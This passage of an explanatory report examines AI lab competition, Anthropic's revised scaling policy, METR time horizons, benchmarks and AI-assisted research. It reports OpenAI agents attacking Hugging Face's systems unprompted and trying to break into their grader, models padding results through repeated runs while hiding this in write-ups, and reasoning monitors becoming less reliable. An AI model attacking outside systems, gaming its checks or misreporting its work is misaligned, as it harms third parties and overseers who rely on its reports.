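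- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so a warning from Anthropic was unlikely to bring in rules for everyone.
- One company might find the strongest safeguards impossible to put in place alone. A RAND report had called the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

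None of these is simply a wish to keep up with competitors. The framework itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives competition more weight, attributing the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

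Anthropic's representatives were blunter with journalists. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition also helps explain why the difficulty of the safeguards mattered so much. Under the old framework, a company that could not meet a requirement was supposed to stop until it could. A developer with no rivals could have waited, perhaps for years, but Anthropic found waiting unacceptable because it expected others to continue.

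The timing is also consistent with a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic wanted to avoid a limit it was approaching. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. The new framework replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic might also have made this change because it had found its limits badly drawn. Williams and Freund note that the demands triggered by crossing a threshold had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed one.

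In the new framework, Anthropic still promises to delay, but the promises depend on its competitors. If it has built an AI system that can replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. But it makes no firm promise to delay if a close rival is careless, which is when pressure to race would be greatest. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

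Commentators disagree about how much the change matters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. He considers "competitive pressures" an oversimplified but not wrong explanation. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest framework to a promise the company would probably not have kept. If they are right that Anthropic was never likely to pause, the change affected the danger less than the headlines suggested, and the public had been relying on a promise that offered little protection.

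This is the case in which a company most openly names competition as a reason for promising less. But Anthropic gave up a commitment about the future, in response to a situation that it said had not happened yet.

### OpenAI's chief scientist on the race

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about where OpenAI's research was heading. Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier". He also wrote that greatly accelerating AI research was not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively, especially in the short term.

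This is close to a description of racing by someone who helps direct it. Pachocki thinks a company must take a certain path to stay in front, but he doubts that everyone should be on that path and moving so fast. OpenAI has made a similar choice before. Around 2017 it focused its research on methods that improve with more computing power, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI.

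Pachocki acknowledged that the safety methods are incomplete. Developers can reward an AI system for behaving well in training, but the good behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. They can also train it on examples of good conduct, but intense training on very hard tasks may later teach it to compromise its principles to reach a goal.

OpenAI's main way of checking for such problems is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to train that reasoning directly, since a model that learned to write only acceptable thoughts could hide the others. Pachocki said this check was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise, and they can do more without writing out any reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests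 that Pachocki was partly trying to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which other developers also let this kind of monitoring decline.

The essay concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns, mandatory safety standards and international coordination, and said OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling where necessary.

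"For much longer" implies that the pace in September was still acceptable. Pachocki also had reasons for speed besides commercial rivalry. He thinks the world will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI, and that automated researchers could help solve alignment. But he warned that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the essay appeared on the same day as an OpenAI report on how much work the company's AI agents were doing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in that report that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". If so, OpenAI's leaders choose the pace, even if the choice feels forced.

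### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that data was stolen and that several days passed before anyone discovered what had happened.

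The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei took it seriously because he thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, and outside investigators examined the case.

The incident proves that OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for a time, but not that OpenAI was racing. Pachocki's explanation was technical. He said the agents had followed their training not to manipulate people but had failed to apply the spirit of other lessons to a new situation. A developer with no competitors could have used the same imperfect methods and had the same accident.

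Competition could still have contributed earlier, if it led OpenAI to run such capable agents before it could control them well enough. Days passed before anyone noticed, which suggests that monitoring was inadequate. We would need to know whether OpenAI rejected better monitoring because it would take too long before we could blame competition for this.

OpenAI later disclosed many other failures. By October 2026, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran and how closely it watched them, since a company that looked less carefully or published less would have a shorter list. The cases are good evidence that the technology was unreliable while companies were already using it widely, but they give little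 indication of why.

### When companies have held back

Companies have also been cautious when caution seemed likely to put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic delayed Mythos by four months and its latest training run by at least six weeks. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack interrupted the work its position depends on. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that in September the company also had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, which had just proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

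Safety frameworks spread through a kind of competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. In his September essay, Amodei also promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever Anthropic's rivals do.

These examples rule out the strongest version of the second premise, that companies sacrifice safety whenever it slows them down. They are less useful for judging how much caution remains, because a company may also hold back a model that is unfinished or too expensive to run. It can also use an unreleased model in its own research, so keeping the model from customers may not slow the race. The training delay Anthropic announced in November is stronger evidence of restraint, because it postpones the more capable model itself.

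Restraint is also easier for a company that is ahead. Anthropic acknowledges this in its framework, which promises delay when no competitor is close. The most informative case would be a company that accepted a long, expensive delay while a careless rival was about to overtake it. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a fast-moving industry, but a small one compared with the six months OpenAI once spent testing GPT-4.

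### How experts rate the danger

A large survey of experts gives an idea of how serious they think the problem is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

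The survey covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states racing to build AI develop and use systems so quickly that they become more likely to release unsafe ones. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

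| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics therefore tied for the highest average severity. The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe also fell by more than half when they imagined practical precautions, which may mean they think racing is easier to restrain than some other dangers. Saeri and colleagues warn that their design cannot confirm this. They described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

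Competitive dynamics did not make the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. This is compatible with the severity ratings, because only people with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity, while everyone answered the question about top concerns. Racing is also mainly a cause of other dangers, so someone who fears AI-designed weapons may choose weapons even if competition makes them likely. Some experts did mention race pressures when they explained why the most severe risks might occur.

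The percentages are informed opinions and could easily be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and some had put themselves forward. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme events much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Because the questions were about what might happen by 2030, the answers cannot show what any company had already done. The survey's last round ended months before Anthropic changed its framework and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

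### Racing, error or ordinary haste?

Showing that a company is racing requires judging what it would have done without close rivals, because developers may hurry for other reasons. A company may need revenue or have impatient investors. A developer who believes that AI will cure diseases might also rush, even without rivals. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

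The right remedy depends on the cause of the problem. If companies are racing, a rule that slows all of them removes the pressure on each to hurry. If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because a training method was flawed, a slower rival would not have prevented the attack, though more time to improve the method might have. A company that hurries because it bears too little of the risk should face stronger liability or supervision, even if it has no competitors.

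One way to tell these explanations apart is to compare how a company behaves when it has a large lead with how it behaves when rivals are close. OpenAI's record fits the racing explanation fairly well. It tested GPT-4 for six months when it was ahead of most competitors, but allowed only days to test o3 when several were close. However, the models and testing methods also changed between 2023 and 2025, so this comparison cannot establish which explanation is right.

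A company racing its rivals is likely to be most willing to drop precautions that delay it, and to keep those that take little time. Anthropic fits this pattern, since it kept its filters and dropped its commitment to pause. But a company that was keeping what had worked and abandoning a promise it considered unrealistic would probably have made the same choices.

Anthropic's new framework will allow a better test. If the company builds one of the highly capable systems the framework describes, has a clear lead, and still does not delay when its safety argument is weak, then rivalry was not the real obstacle. If it does delay, its explanation for dropping the old commitment will become more credible.

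The best evidence would be records that companies made before they had to defend their decisions. A message cutting short a safety test in the week a rival announced a new model would reveal more about the motive than any essay written afterwards. So would a request for more testing time and a manager's reason for refusing it.

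## How fast are AI systems improving?

The third premise of the case for scrutiny is that AI is improving fast enough to make the matter urgent. The speed of improvement is hard to measure because ability has no natural unit. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same size at any temperature, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works this way. Going from 20% to 30% on a test may take a much smaller or much larger advance than going from 80% to 90%. People who call progress fast or slow therefore rely on several imperfect measures, the best known of which is expressed in hours.

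### From human hours to a single number

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. The time horizon isn't how long the AI can work alone, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

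METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, for example, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
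3. It gives the AI model software tools and has it attempt each task six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model earned its score by cheating, and correct the results.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is *P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)*, where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a sixteen-hour task.

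METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is one hour in this example. This 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends it to anyone deciding how much work to hand over without checking the results. Even an 80% success rate is low for many purposes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. If so, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of under four minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

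A model with a 50% success rate can also be reliable on some tasks and hopeless on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell these tasks apart can get much more out of such a model than one would expect from the average.

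### How quickly the horizon is growing

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds. By spring 2025, the company's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over this period, and thought that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and estimated a slightly shorter long-run doubling time of 196 days.

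Later models moved well ahead of that trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

METR published its latest update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added evidence on the abilities that matter most for AI research and development. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.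 This puts progress near the top of the range Cotra thought likely.

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in time horizon. The table shows how a horizon of one working week would grow if each rate continued, which is a calculation and not a forecast.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 weeks | 11 weeks |
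| 4 months | 8 times | 8 weeks | 64 weeks |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 10 weeks | 102 weeks |

In two years, AI systems would be doing projects that take a person three months if they improve at the slowest rate, or two years if they improve at the fastest. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would therefore face a very different technology depending on the rate.

The faster rate may not last. Companies have been putting a growing share of their computing power into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. Once that share is large, it can't keep rising quickly, and further gains will depend on how fast total computing power grows and how much the methods improve. But this limit had not slowed the trend by November 2026.

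### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's typical worker was unusually fast or slow.

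An error of that size would matter little to a legislature. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line shifts but its slope stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, so an estimate of when AI will reach a given level would be off by about that much.

A bias that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

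Long tasks are also the weakest part of the data. METR acknowledged that only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set had measured human times, and by May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates. The working-week figure is therefore rough.

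Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes progress look too fast while models were passing through the easy range. It doesn't explain the latest gains, since today's models are far beyond 30 minutes.

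### Benchmarks that wear out

Most other claims about speed rest on benchmarks. One benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, is a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

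The comparison exaggerates the rise a little. Fable 5.2 could use software tools, unlike the 2025 models. Phan and colleagues had also removed questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. But most of the gain is probably real. The test's makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, and the testing company Artificial Analysis found in October 2026 that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on it.

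SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of programming ability, measured whether models could fix real faults in published software, using automated tests to check each fix. In *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI recounts that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which made them look better than they were. Many of the automated tests that OpenAI checked also rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse. These effects don't cancel out neatly, because a model that had memorised the expected answer would pass a faulty test, while one that found its own correct solution might fail.

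The coding company Cognition launched a stricter test, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. It measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the AI's changes, so code that works but is badly written can fail. Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%. Scores are far lower than on SWE-bench Verified because the standard is higher, not because AI has become worse at programming.

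AI systems now score close to 100% on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. After scores this high, a much better model can gain only a point or two, so progress seems to stop. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, objected that OpenAI had compared Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions, which makes the improvement look bigger than it was.

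Epoch AI tries to get round these limits by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how difficult each test is and how able each model is, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. METR used this index in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. As Mowshowitz (2026) relates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to three times as fast. (How much of this is due to AI doing AI research is a separate question.)

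The index and the time horizon both point to faster progress over the past year. They are not fully independent evidence, since both rely mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed within a week.

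This is a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score. Nobody could have trained Claude on the answer, because nobody had solved the problem. Mathematicians had considered it one of the most important in their subject for more than a century, so it wasn't chosen for being easy to score. METR could only estimate how long such a task would take a person, because nobody had done it. By September, an unreleased OpenAI model had proved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

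Alpöge, an expert, played a substantial part by choosing the problem and steering the early work. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude therefore did far more than check a mathematician's ideas, but it did not decide for itself what was worth proving.

The proof shows what an AI system can do at its best, but it shows much less about how well one usually performs, since it would be just as impressive if Claude had first failed at ten other famous problems. A single result also can't show how fast AI will improve next year. The proof does rule out the idea that the high scores of 2026 come only from memorised answers.

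### Checkable tasks and messy work

AI may have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Developers can therefore run reinforcement learning on millions of attempts without a person judging each one. Training this way is much harder where success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

METR's original tasks were all of a kind that a computer can score. Most benchmarks use the same kind of task, because automatic scoring is cheap and hard to dispute. The usual measures therefore cover the work at which AI is improving fastest, and make its overall progress look faster than it is.

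AI systems do worse when tested on messier work. In METR's original data, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

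*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed case that the time horizon misleads people. It uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the tasks their own employees give it, and compares the results with the horizons METR's method would predict for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For the best models on 1 September, the paper predicted a horizon of 26.7 hours. It also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend would suggest.

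Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's workers are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so they need longer than an employee who knows the project. Naam's predictions also come from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into hours, not from measuring time directly.

Another objection, which Naam discusses, is that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could do 15% of what employees ask for, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would be very short however capable it was. But such differences probably don't account for a factor of 33, and Naam's basic point fits what METR and Epoch AI themselves found.

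However, AI systems can be bad at something and still be improving at it quickly. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, starting from very different levels. If judgement follows the same pattern, AI could be only a few years behind in messy work. Most tests of judgement are too new to show whether it does. OpenAI's internal data are the best evidence so far that it doesn't, but they cover only a few months at one company.

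The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart measures neither how many jobs AI could replace nor how likely it is to take over, although people cite it for both. The chart is a poor guide to when AI will replace managers or teachers. But AI is improving faster at tasks that clearly succeed or fail, such as breaking into computer systems and much of the engineering involved in building AI. This matters for the case for scrutiny because these are among the abilities that worry experts most.

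### Models that the public has not seen

Public measurements are always somewhat out of date. By 23 September, METR (2026) had concluded from early access that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier model Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but it did not publish this until 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. At the current doubling time, the time horizon grows by about a third in seven weeks and slightly more than doubles in four months, the length of the delay Anthropic imposed on the first Mythos.

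METR also has too few staff to test every model, and it warns people not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. Gaps in testing and delays in release both make AI look less advanced than it is. They don't necessarily make progress look slower, because a constant delay shifts the whole trend later without changing its slope. Progress would look slower than it is if companies started keeping their best models private for longer, as they might out of caution or secrecy.

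### Why output per hour has hardly changed

If AI were transforming work, workers should be producing more per hour. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, during which the time horizon grew many times over. The whole economy grew at a rapid annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, but Axios attributed part of this to investment in AI, and building a data centre adds to economic output even if its computers never do any useful work.

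Sceptics can reasonably take the productivity figure as a sign that benchmark scores overstate AI's value to most employers, but large gains in ability can also produce small gains in output for ordinary reasons. If AI could instantly do tasks that take up 30% of a worker's day, the worker could produce at most 43% more, because the other 70% would take as long as before. If one worker in ten used AI this way, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 4%, probably spread over several years. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the AI's work, as they would with a system that fails one time in five.

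Output per hour makes AI progress look slower than it is, because it also depends on how quickly firms buy the technology and reorganise around it. It is a reasonable guide to how soon most people's jobs will change, but it gives late warning of danger, because AI systems can be dangerous before the wider economy adopts them, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

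## Is AI speeding up its own development, and what do experts forecast?

AI has barely changed output per hour across the American economy, but the companies that build it are unusual because much of their work is programming and running experiments on computers, which current systems do well, and their product is better AI. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, progress could keep accelerating. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. People now call this an *intelligence explosion*.

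A strong feedback loop would leave less time for debate. Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. In that time, he thinks, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

### When a feedback loop runs away

AI can help build its successors without causing an intelligence explosion. Each generation speeds up research, but the next one takes more work because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

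Suppose (with invented numbers) that the first generation takes 12 months to build, and that each new one doubles the speed of research. If each generation also requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and the first six take a little over three years in total. If each requires 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, and the first six take more than 11 years.

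AI doubles the speed of research at every step in both cases. The two cases also look similar at first, since two generations take 21 months in one and 27 in the other. Evidence that AI is already helping therefore doesn't show whether progress will run away, which depends on how much AI helps and how quickly research gets harder.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) cites the company's October securities filing, which put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90%.

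A typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and according to the filing, the increase was over 45 times by the third quarter. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

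In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's AI research and development AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported the main result, that Claude led about a quarter of this research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

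This estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. The figure depends heavily on how the raters distinguish leading a task from helping with it. The rise since February is more convincing, because a generous standard would have inflated the February figure too.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

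People may also mistake an increase in speed for an equal increase in value. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times.

### Why experiments are hard to run

Randomised trials would be better evidence than people's impressions, but they have become difficult to run. In August 2025, METR started a trial comparing developers working with and without AI, but decided in February 2026 that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). A growing number of developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the developers who gained most from AI stayed away, the trial would have made it look less useful than it was.

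A pilot in November avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that better models speed up at least one kind of AI research, although the task had a clear score and a person chose it.

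Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the same model rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

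### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company judged this by its own measures. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that can set its own questions.

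By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This figure measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. The company's spending on agents is a better sign that they are useful. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing power a day on agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

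The same figures show how much still depends on people. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Researchers also handed very little high-level planning to the agents.

### Two attempts at research without people

Outside researchers have tested whether AI can do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to improve a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper.

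On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains from repeating runs, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, although their written reasoning showed they knew this would mislead. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A researcher using these systems would have to check all their work, which would use up part of the time saved.

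Newer models did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorised in training. Fable 5 failed to match the original even when Epoch gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble making the right idea work even when they had it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, then had the papers' authors assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

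*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When they got bad reviews, they added caveats to their existing findings. They also managed their resources poorly. R&D World reports that one agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use.

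Better software around the models might have helped, and two-thirds of the co-authors had said beforehand that inadequate software could explain a failure. But when the team repeated one experiment with different software and another version of Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared. The sample is still very small, with only two questions and one method. The experiments show that mid-2026 models could not reliably replace a researcher, but not how often a model might succeed.

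AI agents do much better when their progress toward a goal can be scored. In an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

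### From more code to faster progress

The companies' figures and the outside tests can both be right. The tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues left out the people who would normally choose a promising direction and notice a bad result. An AI system that fails on its own can still help those people work much faster.

The gain from a large increase in code also shrinks at each step towards better AI. First, coding is only part of a researcher's job. METR (2026) estimated the gain in productivity with a standard economic formula, *Mᵝ*, where *M* is how many times as much code researchers produce and *β* is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive.

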